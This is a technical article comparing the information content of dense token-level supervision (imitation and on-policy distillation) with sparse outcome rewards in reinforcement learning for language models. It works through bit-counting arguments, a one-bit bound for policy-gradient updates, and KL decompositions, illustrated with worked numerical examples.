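# Supervision density in token-level imitation and in reinforcement learning from outcome rewards

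## The two training signals and the claim about them

Supervision density is the amount of feedback a training signal gives per token of a training example. A language model can learn from dense supervision, in which a teacher supplies a target or a score for every token of an answer, or from sparse supervision, in which a checker grades only the finished answer. In autumn 2025 several researchers compared the two by counting bits. They calculated that dense supervision provides information in proportion to the answer's length, while sparse supervision provides about one bit per answer. Some authors now treat this difference as a reason to expect dense supervision to make training much more efficient. Whether it does depends on what information the bits carry and how each method uses them.

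### How a model writes and how it learns

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. At each step the model takes in the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the prefix and repeats. For a prompt $x$ and an answer of $N$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the probability of the whole answer is therefore a product:

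$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model's policy. A rollout, or episode, is one complete answer sampled from the model during training.

The running example is a mathematics problem that the model answers in 4,000 tokens, mostly working, with the final result at the end. The model's pass rate on this problem, the fraction of its answers that reach the right result, is 1/8. The numbers are invented, and every answer has the same length for simplicity. There are three common ways to raise the pass rate.

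One is imitation. A stronger model, the teacher, writes a correct answer, and the trainer runs the weaker model, the student, over that text. At each position training raises the probability of the token that the teacher wrote, by minimising

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A 4,000-token answer gives the student 4,000 targets, and the correction is larger wherever the student had assigned the teacher's token a low probability. Practitioners call this method supervised fine-tuning, or off-policy distillation when the text comes from a teacher model. "Off-policy" means that the student's own policy did not produce the text. Pretraining on internet text uses the same loss.

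In reinforcement learning the student writes the answers itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out the usual arrangement, in which the trainer samples answers from the current policy, attaches one scalar reward to each and tries to raise the average. With an outcome reward the scalar is 1 if the final result checks out and 0 if not. A policy-gradient method then moves the parameters in the direction

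$$A\sum_{t=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where the advantage $A$ is the reward minus some baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of answers to the same problem and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline; the original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the student writes eight answers to the example problem and one is right. The mean is 1/8, so the right answer has an advantage of 7/8 and each wrong one −1/8. That one number multiplies the gradient of all 4,000 tokens in its rollout, including the false starts in the right answer and the sound steps in the wrong ones. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the parameters stay where they were.

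In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer, and the teacher model computes its own probability for each token given the preceding text. A token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token probability 1/2 and the teacher 1/16, the score is −3 bits, and training makes that token less likely. A 4,000-token rollout yields 4,000 such scores, whether or not the answer was right.

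Kevin Lu, in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post from an American AI company, sorts the methods along two lines, and the same sorting serves here:

| Method | Who writes the text | Feedback | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (supervised fine-tuning, off-policy distillation) | Teacher or another outside source | A target for every token | Dense |
| Policy gradient with an outcome reward | Student | One score for the whole answer | Sparse |
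| On-policy distillation | Student | A teacher's score for every token | Dense |

Imitation and reinforcement learning differ in both who writes the text and how dense the feedback is, so either could explain a difference in results. Comparing on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning removes the first difference, because the student writes the text in both. But as *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) points out, this comparison still changes the source of the signal as well as its granularity, so it doesn't isolate the effect of density. A teacher model replaces a checker, and a good teacher can often already solve the problem.

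### Units for the comparison

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so three bits identify one of eight equally likely options. The surprisal of an event is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it beforehand. A success with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, while a failure with probability 7/8 has a surprisal of only 0.19 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If the next token has three candidates with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the entropy is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot2=1.5$ bits.

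Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It equals the entropy of the first minus the average entropy that remains after seeing the second. If the result of a problem is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8, its entropy is 3 bits. A hint about whether the result is even or odd leaves four candidates, or 2 bits, so the mutual information between hint and result is 1 bit. It is still 1 bit if the hint comes at the end of a thousand-word letter about something else.

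The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far apart two distributions are, and it has two directions. Write $\pi_T$ for the teacher and let $v$ run over the possible next tokens:

$$\text{forward KL}=\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log_2\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)},\qquad \text{reverse KL}=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log_2\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}.$$

The forward KL averages over what the teacher would write, and the reverse KL averages over what the student would write. If the teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the student gives them 7/8 and 1/8, the forward KL is 0.60 bits and the reverse KL is 0.46 bits. As the student's probability for the second token shrinks towards zero, the forward KL grows without limit, because the student almost never writes a token that the teacher writes half the time. The reverse KL never exceeds 1 bit. Imitating sampled teacher text reduces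 the forward KL, and the token scores in on-policy distillation, as Lu sets it up, reduce the reverse KL.

### Where the claim comes from

The oldest of the commonly cited sources, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, does not deal with rewards. It compares two kinds of label for a classifier, the correct class alone (a hard target) and a teacher network's probabilities for all the classes (a soft target). When soft targets have high entropy, they wrote, "they provide much more information per training case than hard targets". Yann LeCun added reinforcement learning to the comparison in a keynote in December 2016. In his slides from the following month, *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017), he assigned "a few bits for some samples" to pure reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample to supervised learning, and millions to the prediction of raw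 input such as video, though he called the millions "unreliable bits". The slide's heading was about how much information the machine needs to predict. By LeCun (2019), it was about how much information the machine is given during learning, which is closer to how people now use the comparison.

The version for language models developed within a few weeks in 2025. Much of it uses O(N) for a quantity that grows in proportion to the number of tokens N, and O(1) for one that stays under a fixed limit however long the answer is.

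- In September John Schulman, in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, wrote that supervised learning "arguably" provides O(number of tokens) bits per episode and policy-gradient methods only O(1), which he used to explain why a very small trainable add-on to a frozen model was enough for reinforcement learning.
- On 9 October Toby Ord, in the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), set a token's worth of information for every token in pretraining against a single bit after thousands or millions of tokens in reinforcement learning.
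- Later that month the researcher Andrej Karpathy told the Dwarkesh Podcast that learning from an outcome reward is like "sucking supervision through a straw", since training promotes every token of a successful answer, wrong turns included.
- Lu's post, also from October, holds that reinforcement learning imparts a fixed number of bits per episode "regardless of the number of tokens used", against O(N) for distillation.
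- Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast, put the two signals into formulas: for a pass rate $p$, a label gives $-\log p$ bits per sample and a right-or-wrong verdict at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$.

These statements differ more than they seem to. Karpathy's complaint is mostly about credit assignment, the problem of working out which tokens earned the reward, which a count of bits doesn't measure. Patel's formulas ignore the number of possible answers, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. Suppose there are only two answers, and the student gives the right one probability 1/8. A label then carries 3 bits. A verdict of "wrong" on the other answer also identifies the right one, so it carries 3 bits too, but Patel's formula gives 0.54. The figures differ because his formula for labels measures the surprisal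 of one particular fact, while his formula for rewards averages over attempts. With a vocabulary of 100,000, his conclusion still holds, because "wrong" rules out only one candidate.

Most of the 2025 authors also hedged. Schulman called his figure an upper bound and thought it might hold only for policy-gradient methods. Ord warned that a higher ceiling for one kind of training doesn't guarantee more learning, and Patel headed a passage "Fewer bits, sure, but very valuable bits". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the argument with less caution, calling it "compelling" and saying that the difference in bits translates "directly into training efficiency". Of the 2025 authors, Lu comes closest to making that claim, and he ran an experiment to support it.

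### Three things that "more information" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using "more information" in several senses. The plainest is the size of the signal, meaning the number of bits needed to write it down given what the student already expects. Schulman estimates that language-model datasets typically contain about 1 bit per token by this measure, so a teacher's answer to the example problem comes to something like 4,000 bits and the outcome reward to at most 1. The ratios in the thousands come from these numbers. But this measure doesn't account for what the signal is about or for repetition in what the student learns. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that repetition matters in on-policy distillation because a rollout of N tokens contains N different prefixes, but two of them may push the parameters in nearly the same direction, so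 counting tokens can greatly overstate the signal that a trainer can reuse.

Another measure is mutual information, which is how much the signal reveals about some unknown target. Its value depends on the target chosen. Schulman's more careful derivation uses the unknown reward function, but other choices give very different numbers for the same text. If the result of the example problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, the teacher's 4,000 tokens can reveal at most $\log_2 1000\approx 10$ bits about it, however long the working is. The other few thousand bits concern the method, the notation and the teacher's habits of phrasing. All of them are useful for copying the teacher, but a student that only has to solve problems needs the method and not the phrasing.

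Teacher scores on the student's own text need the same care, since they measure agreement with the teacher given the prefix. Lu gives an example in which a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but the wrong final answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the reasoning before it.

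Practitioners usually care about how far a given amount of training lifts the pass rate above 1/8. This is measured in pass rate gained per rollout or per GPU-hour, which can't be calculated from a count of bits alone. Hinton and colleagues had already seen the difference between the information in a signal and its effect on training when they worked with handwritten digits. Their teacher model might rate one image of a 2 as a thousand times more likely to be a 3 than a 7, and another image the reverse, with all of these probabilities at a millionth or less. Those ratios contain a good deal of information about how the teacher generalises, but they hardly influence the student's loss because the probabilities are so close to zero. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened the teacher's distribution during training so that this information could affect the student.

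*DIAL-OPD* (2026) reports on-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher into a 0.6-billion-parameter student, scoring either every token or a random subset under the same budget of updates. Accuracy was 38.4% when a random 80% of the tokens were scored and 30.2% when all of them were, and every share tested from 40% to 90% beat the full set. The paper acknowledges that such a small student may be unable to use everything a larger teacher offers. The result shows that scoring more tokens can stop helping or even hurt, but it doesn't show that a single score would work as well, because 40% of a 4,000-token answer is still 1,600 scores.

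The blog essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) goes furthest in separating the amount of information in a training signal from its usefulness. It accepts the bit counts and tries to explain why reinforcement learning still produces strong gains in as few as ten steps. It argues that next-token prediction supplies many bits about the wrong objective, most of which act as noise for the task at hand, while the single bit from an outcome reward concerns exactly what the trainer wants. The essay labels itself speculative and reports no measurements of its own, and an outcome reward can be noisy too, as Karpathy's wrong turns illustrate. The number of bits also still matters, because a few relevant bits can be enough when the pretrained model is already close to solving the task but could not teach a model language from scratch.

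## Counting the bits in an outcome reward

Schulman's figure of about one bit per episode comes from a short proof in the Thinking Machines post. The unknown is the reward function $R$, the rule for which answers earn the reward. In the example problem, not knowing $R$ means not knowing the right result. The proof puts an upper bound on how much one parameter update can reveal about $R$, given the training history $h$. This history includes every earlier rollout and reward, so it determines the model's current parameters.

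### The one-bit bound

For a single rollout $y$ the policy-gradient update is a vector times a number:

$$G=A\,S,\qquad S=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The score vector $S$ has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that makes the rollout more likely. The number $A$ is the advantage. Writing $I$ for mutual information and $H$ for entropy, the proof runs:

$$\begin{aligned}
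I(G;R\mid h)&\le I(S,A;R\mid h)\\
&=I(S;R\mid h)+I(A;R\mid S,h)\\
&=I(A;R\mid S,h)\\
&\le H(A\mid h).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the data processing inequality, which holds that no calculation on data can increase the information it contains about something else. The product of $S$ and $A$ is calculated from the pair, so it can't contain more information about $R$ than the pair does. The second line splits the pair's information into the information in $S$ and what $A$ adds. The third drops the term for $S$, because the model generated the rollout from its current parameters and fresh random draws before the checker scored it, so $S$ contains no information about $R$ given the history. The last line holds because no quantity can contain more information than its own entropy.

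An advantage is a real number and could encode any number of bits, so Schulman rounds it to one of $B$ values. Its entropy is then at most $\log_2 B$ bits. With a right-or-wrong reward and a baseline fixed in advance, $B$ is 2 and the limit is 1 bit. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the answer or the size of the model.

The checker's verdict adds at most one bit to the update, even though the update to an 8-billion-parameter model is a list of 8 billion numbers. Nearly all the information in that list is about the rollout, and the trainer could compute every entry of $S$ before the checker ran. The verdict only determines the multiplier, which is 7/8 or −1/8 in the example if the baseline is the pass rate, so only two updates are possible for any given rollout.

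The bound limits how much an update can reveal about correct answers, but not how far it moves the model or whether the move helps. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B on synthetic school arithmetic with rewards assigned by coin toss, and proved that such rewards carry zero bits about correctness. One checkpoint, which scored 13.5% before this training, still gained 26.8 points on average. The effect was erratic, with four of the eight runs producing most of the gain and changes at nearby checkpoints ranging from −11.8 points upwards. Some models evidently improve without information about correctness, but that information made nearly all the difference at a slightly earlier checkpoint, which started at 2.5% and gained 4.3 points from random rewards and 79.5 from correct ones.

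### How the pass rate changes the count

A right-or-wrong reward reaches 1 bit only when both verdicts are equally likely. For a pass rate $p$ its entropy is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Pass rate | Average bits per verdict | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.54 | 3 | 0.19 |
| 1/100 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 0.014 |
| 1/100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 | 0.000014 |

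The example problem's 0.54 bits per rollout, averaged over one success and seven failures, is still an upper bound. Suppose half the rollouts stop without stating a result. Their failure is predictable before grading, so their rewards carry no information. The other half must then pass a quarter of the time, which gives 0.81 bits each, and the average over all rollouts drops to 0.41 bits.

The one-bit limit applies to the average over rollouts, so a single rare success can exceed it. At a pass rate of 1/100,000, a success provides 16.6 bits. On average, 100,000 rollouts include one such success, and all the failures together add about 1.4 bits. The total is about 18 bits from 100,000 complete answers, whereas a teacher who wrote out the right answer would supply the 16.6 bits at once. The policy gradient also doesn't scale the advantage to how unlikely the success was. If one rollout in a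 group of eight succeeds, its advantage is 7/8 whether the true pass rate is 1/8 or 1/100,000.

### Patel's logarithmic axis

Patel calculates the information a trainer gets per unit of compute by multiplying samples per unit of compute by bits per sample. His argument about bits per sample depends on how he draws the pass-rate axis. A pass/fail reward carries at least half a bit when the pass rate is between about 11% and 89%. That range covers most of an ordinary axis from 0 to 1, which makes outcome rewards look informative most of the time, but it covers less than a fifth of a logarithmic axis from 1/100,000 to 1. Patel prefers the logarithmic axis because he takes scaling laws to imply that every tenfold rise in pass rate requires the same compute. Going from 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 would then take as much compute as going from 1/10,000 to 1/1,000, and a model would spend most of its training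 at pass rates where the reward carries almost no information.

Pretraining scaling laws don't quite imply this. They relate compute to loss, and for a one-token answer the loss is $-\log p$. With base-10 logarithms, a pass rate of 1/100,000 is a loss of 5. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power $-\alpha$, cutting it from 5 to 4 takes $(5/4)^{1/\alpha}$ times as much compute, and cutting it from 2 to 1 takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much. For example, if $\alpha=0.1$, these factors are about 9 and 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes more compute than the last, so most of the compute would go to the range where verdicts are informative. This calculation also has a weakness, because it takes a law that describes averages over huge amounts of text and applies it to a single answer.

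In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that it typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computation at answering time. Those models could already solve many of the problems, so his data don't cover the climb from a success rate of 1/100,000 either. A fixed shortage of bits per token also couldn't explain such a shallow scaling curve by itself, since it would multiply the training needed for every score by the same factor.

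Patel's conclusion about very hard problems doesn't depend on the axis. A model that passes once in 100,000 attempts gets 0.0002 bits per rollout, however much compute the next improvement takes. His claim that this describes most of training remains unsupported.

### Groups of rollouts

GRPO scores several answers, or rollouts, to the same problem together. Eight right-or-wrong verdicts carry at most 8 bits. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for independent rollouts that puts their entropy at 8 × 0.54, or about 4.3 bits, when the pass rate is 1/8. This figure overstates how much the verdicts tell us about the right result, because rollouts often agree. Suppose five of the eight end in 612, two in 84 and one in 417. The problem has only one right result, so the verdicts carry at most 2 bits, enough to distinguish four possibilities: 612 is right,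 84 is right, 417 is right, or none of them is.

If the rollouts end in $M$ distinct results, the verdicts can form $M+1$ patterns and carry at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits, so eight rollouts give at most 3.2 bits about the correct result. They usually give much less, because the patterns are far from equally likely. For example, if the correct result is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 999 and the eight rollouts end in eight different numbers in that range, the verdicts carry 0.09 bits.

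Schulman counted 320,000 bits for a training run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each, at one bit per sample. If each problem has a single right answer, its 32 samples reveal at most $\log_2 33\approx 5$ bits, and the total falls to about 50,000. The lower total supports his argument that a small adapter can store all the information the rewards provide.

The $M+1$ limit does not hold for tasks with many acceptable answers. For example, eight different programs written for the same task can pass or fail in any combination, which allows 256 patterns and restores the ceiling of 8 bits. The limit also does not hold if the reward depends on the working as well as the final answer, because two rollouts with the same answer can then earn different rewards.

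Part of this information never reaches the model. If all eight rollouts fail, the checker has ruled out 612, 84 and 417, which would be worth knowing. But the advantages are then all zero, so there is no update, and the same is true if all eight succeed. The probability of a mixed group is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8,$$

which Zhu and colleagues evaluate as 99.2% at a pass rate of 1/2 and 65.6% at 1/8. At 1/100 it is 7.7%. In the running example, then, about a third of the groups produce no update after the model has written 32,000 tokens.

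Some mixed groups can also drive stronger updates than others. Zhu and colleagues use a leave-one-out baseline, the mean reward of the other seven rollouts, and find that the average squared advantage is 16/49 in a group with four successes and 7/49 in a group with one. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) gives more rollouts to prompts with a high $p(1-p)$, which also peaks at $p = 1/2$ and is zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. Because $p$ is unknown, the method estimates it from earlier rollouts.

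To test whether balanced groups speed up learning, Zhu and colleagues steered lopsided groups towards a 50% pass rate. They restarted the model partway through one of its own successes on problems it mostly failed, and partway through one of its failures on problems it mostly solved. In software-engineering tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model matched the best score of ordinary training in half the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model came within evaluation noise of it in about two thirds of the time. Part of the saving came from not generating the replayed text. Zhu and colleagues don't estimate how much the results vary between training runs.

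Their ablation on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model is more informative. Ordinary training took 211 steps to reach its best training score. Giving the model a head start on hard problems cut that to 186, and also starting it from a failed opening on easy ones cut it to 110. A head start might help for many reasons, but a failed opening contains no hint of the right answer. The large gain from failed openings therefore fits the idea that a model learns more when its successes and failures are balanced, although it may also have benefited from practice at recovering from mistakes.

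### Bits per generated token

Outcome rewards look worst when their information is measured per token. The example problem yields 0.54 bits for 4,000 tokens, or 0.00014 bits per token. In his essay for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable episode length for early reasoning models, because DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. At that length, a single right-or-wrong verdict supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token.

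For long agentic tasks, Ord started from tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, including both input and output. Ord guessed that the model wrote about a million of these, so the outcome reward provides less than 0.000001 bits per token. He compared this with roughly 3 bits per token of text once pretraining is well under way, and got a ratio on the order of a million.

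The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* adds that generating a token takes more GPU time than reading one from existing text, because generation at long lengths is limited by how fast the hardware can move data from memory. The ratio is therefore worse per GPU-hour than per token.

Ord warned that these numbers are only ceilings, and that 1 bit per episode is reached only at a 50% pass rate. He also noted that whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment may be worth very little. But he still expected a millionfold gap to matter in practice. He thought the main effect would be narrower models, which improve at the tasks they train on but pick up fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere.

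Bits per token is also a poor guide to how long answers should be. If the model could attempt the example problem in 1,000 tokens, but with a pass rate of only 1/100, each rollout would yield 0.08 bits, or 0.00008 bits per token. The 4,000-token answers yield more bits both per rollout and per token, because the longer working moves the pass rate closer to 1/2.

### What escapes the bound

A graded reward can carry more information than a pass/fail reward. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 can carry up to $\log_2 11\approx 3.5$ bits, but it reaches that maximum only if the model is equally likely to earn each score. Ord noted that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

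Rewarding each step separately can make the maximum number of bits grow with the length of the answer. If a checker marks each of 20 steps right or wrong, the marks can carry up to 20 bits. They carry fewer if one mistake makes all the later steps wrong, because the later marks are then predictable. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Qi Lu, 2025), which summarizes an analysis by Yingru Li, gives the entropy of the rewards as the limit for an update with a separate advantage at each step.

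Extra bits have to come from extra checks, not from dividing one final reward among the tokens. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes an ideal version of such a division. At each point in a rollout the model has some probability $p$ of eventually succeeding, and $-\log_2 p$ is the number of bits it still needs. A useful token raises $p$ and so reduces that number. Over a successful rollout on the example problem the reductions add up to 3 bits, and a trainer who knew $p$ at every point could credit each token with its share of the progress. This would deal with Karpathy's complaint about wrong turns. In practice a second network has to estimate $p$. If it learns only from final rewards, its estimates can help a trainer make better use of earlier rewards, but they don't increase the information in the next one.

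Text from outside the model, such as the error message a coding agent reads after running a program during its rollout, can depend on what the task requires. $S$ is then no longer independent of $R$, and the third line of the proof fails. Ordinary policy-gradient training still uses the message only as context, raising or lowering the probability of the tokens that the model wrote around it. Schulman suggested that an algorithm that also learned to predict its observations might extract far more from each episode. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) addresses this wider problem and treats what information an agent should seek and retain as a design choice.

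At Schulman's rough figure of 1 bit per token, a 300-token error message would supply about 300 bits, while the final pass-or-fail result supplies at most one. Many of those 300 bits would concern file paths and line numbers, so a method that learns from error messages still has to pick out the few that help with the next attempt.

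## Counting the bits in a teacher's tokens

The usual way to count the information in teacher-written text is to add up the student's surprisal at every token. Ord reaches this count in stages in his essay for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits on average, and using a trained model's predictions reduces it to the model's current log loss, which is its average surprisal per token. Schulman's estimate of 1 bit per token, which gave 4,000 bits for the teacher's answer to the example problem, is such a log loss.

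In his Thinking Machines post, Schulman warned that this figure is too high. The log loss summed over a first pass through a dataset is a description length, the number of bits needed to write the dataset down. A model would need that much capacity to memorize the text, but much less to learn the parts that carry over to other text.

### Splitting the log loss

Even a perfect copy of the teacher couldn't predict every token, because the teacher draws its tokens at random. At any given prefix, the student's expected surprisal therefore has two parts:

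$$\underbrace{-\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log_2\pi_\theta(v)}_{\text{log loss}}=\underbrace{-\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log_2\pi_T(v)}_{\text{teacher's entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log_2\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}}_{\text{forward KL}}$$

Suppose the teacher begins three quarters of its answers with "Let" and the rest with "We", while the student gives each word probability 1/2. The student's average log loss on the first word is 1 bit, of which 0.81 bits is the teacher's entropy and 0.19 is the forward KL. A student that already matched the teacher would still have an average log loss of 0.81 bits, but it would have nothing left to learn about the teacher's distribution over first words.

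Thinking Machines tried the extreme case, in which teacher and student are the same model. Lu sampled answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to a set of chat prompts, then fine-tuned the same model on them. The forward KL was zero at the start, so the answers held no information about the teacher that the student lacked. Yet every practical learning rate lowered the model's score on a test of instruction following. Lu suggests this may happen because any finite batch differs slightly from the distribution that produced it. Training would move the model towards those chance differences, and the old samples would then no longer match the model's own distribution.

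The split between entropy and KL also depends on how the teacher samples. If the teacher always writes its most probable token, its entropy is zero and the whole log loss is KL. The student then learns about this deterministic version of the teacher, and the text doesn't show how close in probability the second-best token was.

### What one answer reveals about its teacher

Mutual information needs an unknown, and here the unknown is which teacher wrote the answer. Let $K$ stand for the teacher, one of several that the student considers possible, and let $\pi_K$ be that teacher's distribution. Let $\bar\pi$ be the average of the possible teachers' predictions, with each teacher weighted by how probable it is given the tokens so far. For an answer $Y$ of $N$ tokens,

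$$\begin{aligned}
I(Y;K\mid x)&=\sum_{t=1}^{N} I(Y_t;K\mid x,Y_{<t})\\
&=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_K(\cdot\mid x,Y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,Y_{<t})\big)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the chain rule, by which the information in a sequence is the sum of what each token adds to the tokens before it. The second line comes from comparing two readers of the next token, one who knows the teacher and predicts with $\pi_K$, and one who doesn't and predicts with $\bar\pi$. The token's information about $K$ is the second reader's average surprisal minus the first reader's, which is the forward KL.

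If the student's own predictions equal $\bar\pi$, the information in the answer is exactly the sum of its per-token forward KL terms. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, prove this for text from any source that writes token by token. They also work out what happens with any other predictor, which in the present notation gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_K\|\pi_\theta)\big]=I(Y;K\mid x)+\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\|\pi_\theta)\big].$$

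The last term can't be negative, so for an ordinary student the sum of forward KL terms is an upper bound on the information.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose there are two equally likely teachers, and when choosing between "Let" and "We", one writes "Let" with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. The first such choice in an answer carries 0.19 bits about which teacher is writing. After seeing "Let", a student that averages over the teachers gives the first one probability 3/4, and the next such choice carries only 0.14 bits. The total stays below 1 bit however long the answer is, because there are only two candidates. A student that kept giving each word probability 1/2 would have a forward KL of 0.19 bits every time. Over a hundred choices that adds up to 19 bits, even though the choices together carry less than 1 bit about which teacher is writing.

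Real students fall somewhere in between. A language model can pick up the teacher's habits from the prefix within one answer, but its parameters stay fixed until the next update, so summing the KL over a batch counts the same habits again in each answer.

If the forward KL in the example problem is 0.1 bits per token, the answer carries at most 400 bits about the teacher, and the other 3,600 bits of log loss come from the teacher's random choices. An outcome reward carries at most 0.54 bits at a pass rate of 1/8, so the ratio is about 740, compared with 7,400 by the usual count. This ratio depends heavily on the assumed 0.1. For a student that nearly matches its teacher, the forward KL might be 0.001 bits per token. An answer would then carry at most 4 bits, although the log loss would still be about 0.9 bits per token.

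Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the same sum a meaning that doesn't require a list of possible teachers. Imagine a sender who has both the teacher and the student, and a receiver who has only the student. The sender wants the receiver to end up with some answer sampled from the teacher, and doesn't mind which one. A known coding method does this in an average of

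$$\mathrm{KL}+\log_2(1+\mathrm{KL})+4$$

bits. If the whole answer goes as one message, a KL of 400 bits costs about 413 bits, whereas sending one particular answer would cost about 4,000. Sender and receiver then train their copies of the student on the new answer and repeat. By the end the receiver has the trained student, and the messages took little more than the sum of the KL terms. That sum therefore limits how many bits it takes to describe what training did to the student, provided both sides start with the same prompts, initial model and training procedure. Finzi and colleagues add that a measure like this can't tell whether the student learned anything relevant to a particular task.

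### One sampled token or the whole distribution

A teacher can also supply its probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. With the two teachers above, seeing 3/4 for "Let" and 1/4 for "We" identifies the first teacher. This provides one bit of information, compared with 0.19 bits from a sampled word. The advantage can be larger when the teachers almost agree, because a sampled token then provides almost no information about which teacher it came from, while the exact probabilities still differ in some decimal place.

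Those decimal places make the number of bits hard to determine. Suppose the teacher's probability for "Let" could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Recording it in steps of a hundredth takes 6.6 bits, and in steps of a thousandth 10 bits. Each further digit adds 3.3 bits, although the student's writing would soon stop changing noticeably. Raw storage is no better a measure, because it also depends on the chosen precision. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the distributions for the example answer take up 9.6 billion bits at 16 bits per entry and half that at 8.

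Jeon and colleagues use rate–distortion theory to handle the same difficulty for sources with continuous parameters. They ask how many bits about the source are needed to keep predictions within a chosen KL divergence of the true ones. This number can be finite even when specifying the parameters exactly would take infinitely many bits, but it depends on the divergence allowed. A claim about how many bits a full distribution contains therefore means little without a stated precision.

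*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) uses the fact that a single token sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the full forward KL. The expected cross-entropy loss on that token differs from the KL only by the teacher's entropy, which doesn't depend on the student's parameters. Training on sampled tokens therefore gives the correct gradient on average, but sampling adds noise that training on the full distribution avoids.

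The noise in the gradient from a sampled token can exceed the signal. In the example, the teacher writes "Let" with probability 3/4, and the student gives it 1/2. The gradient with respect to the student's logit for "Let", which is the raw score behind that probability, is −1/2 when the teacher writes "Let" and +1/2 when it writes "We". Its average is −1/4 and its standard deviation is 0.43, whereas training on the teacher's full distribution gives −1/4 every time. If the student already matches the teacher, the sampled gradient averages zero but still has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the full distribution always gives zero. Lu suspected that this kind of noise damaged Qwen3-32B when it trained on its own answers.

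Scores on student-written text have the same problem. For the reverse KL, *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) gives the variance of the one-token estimate at a given prefix as

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)\right)^2.$$

In the "Let" and "We" example, with logarithms to base 2, the reverse KL is 0.21 bits. The estimate from one token is either −0.58 or 1 bit, with a standard deviation of 0.79 bits. Summing over the whole vocabulary removes this variance at the given prefix, as *KL for a KL* (2026) points out, but the prefixes are still random.

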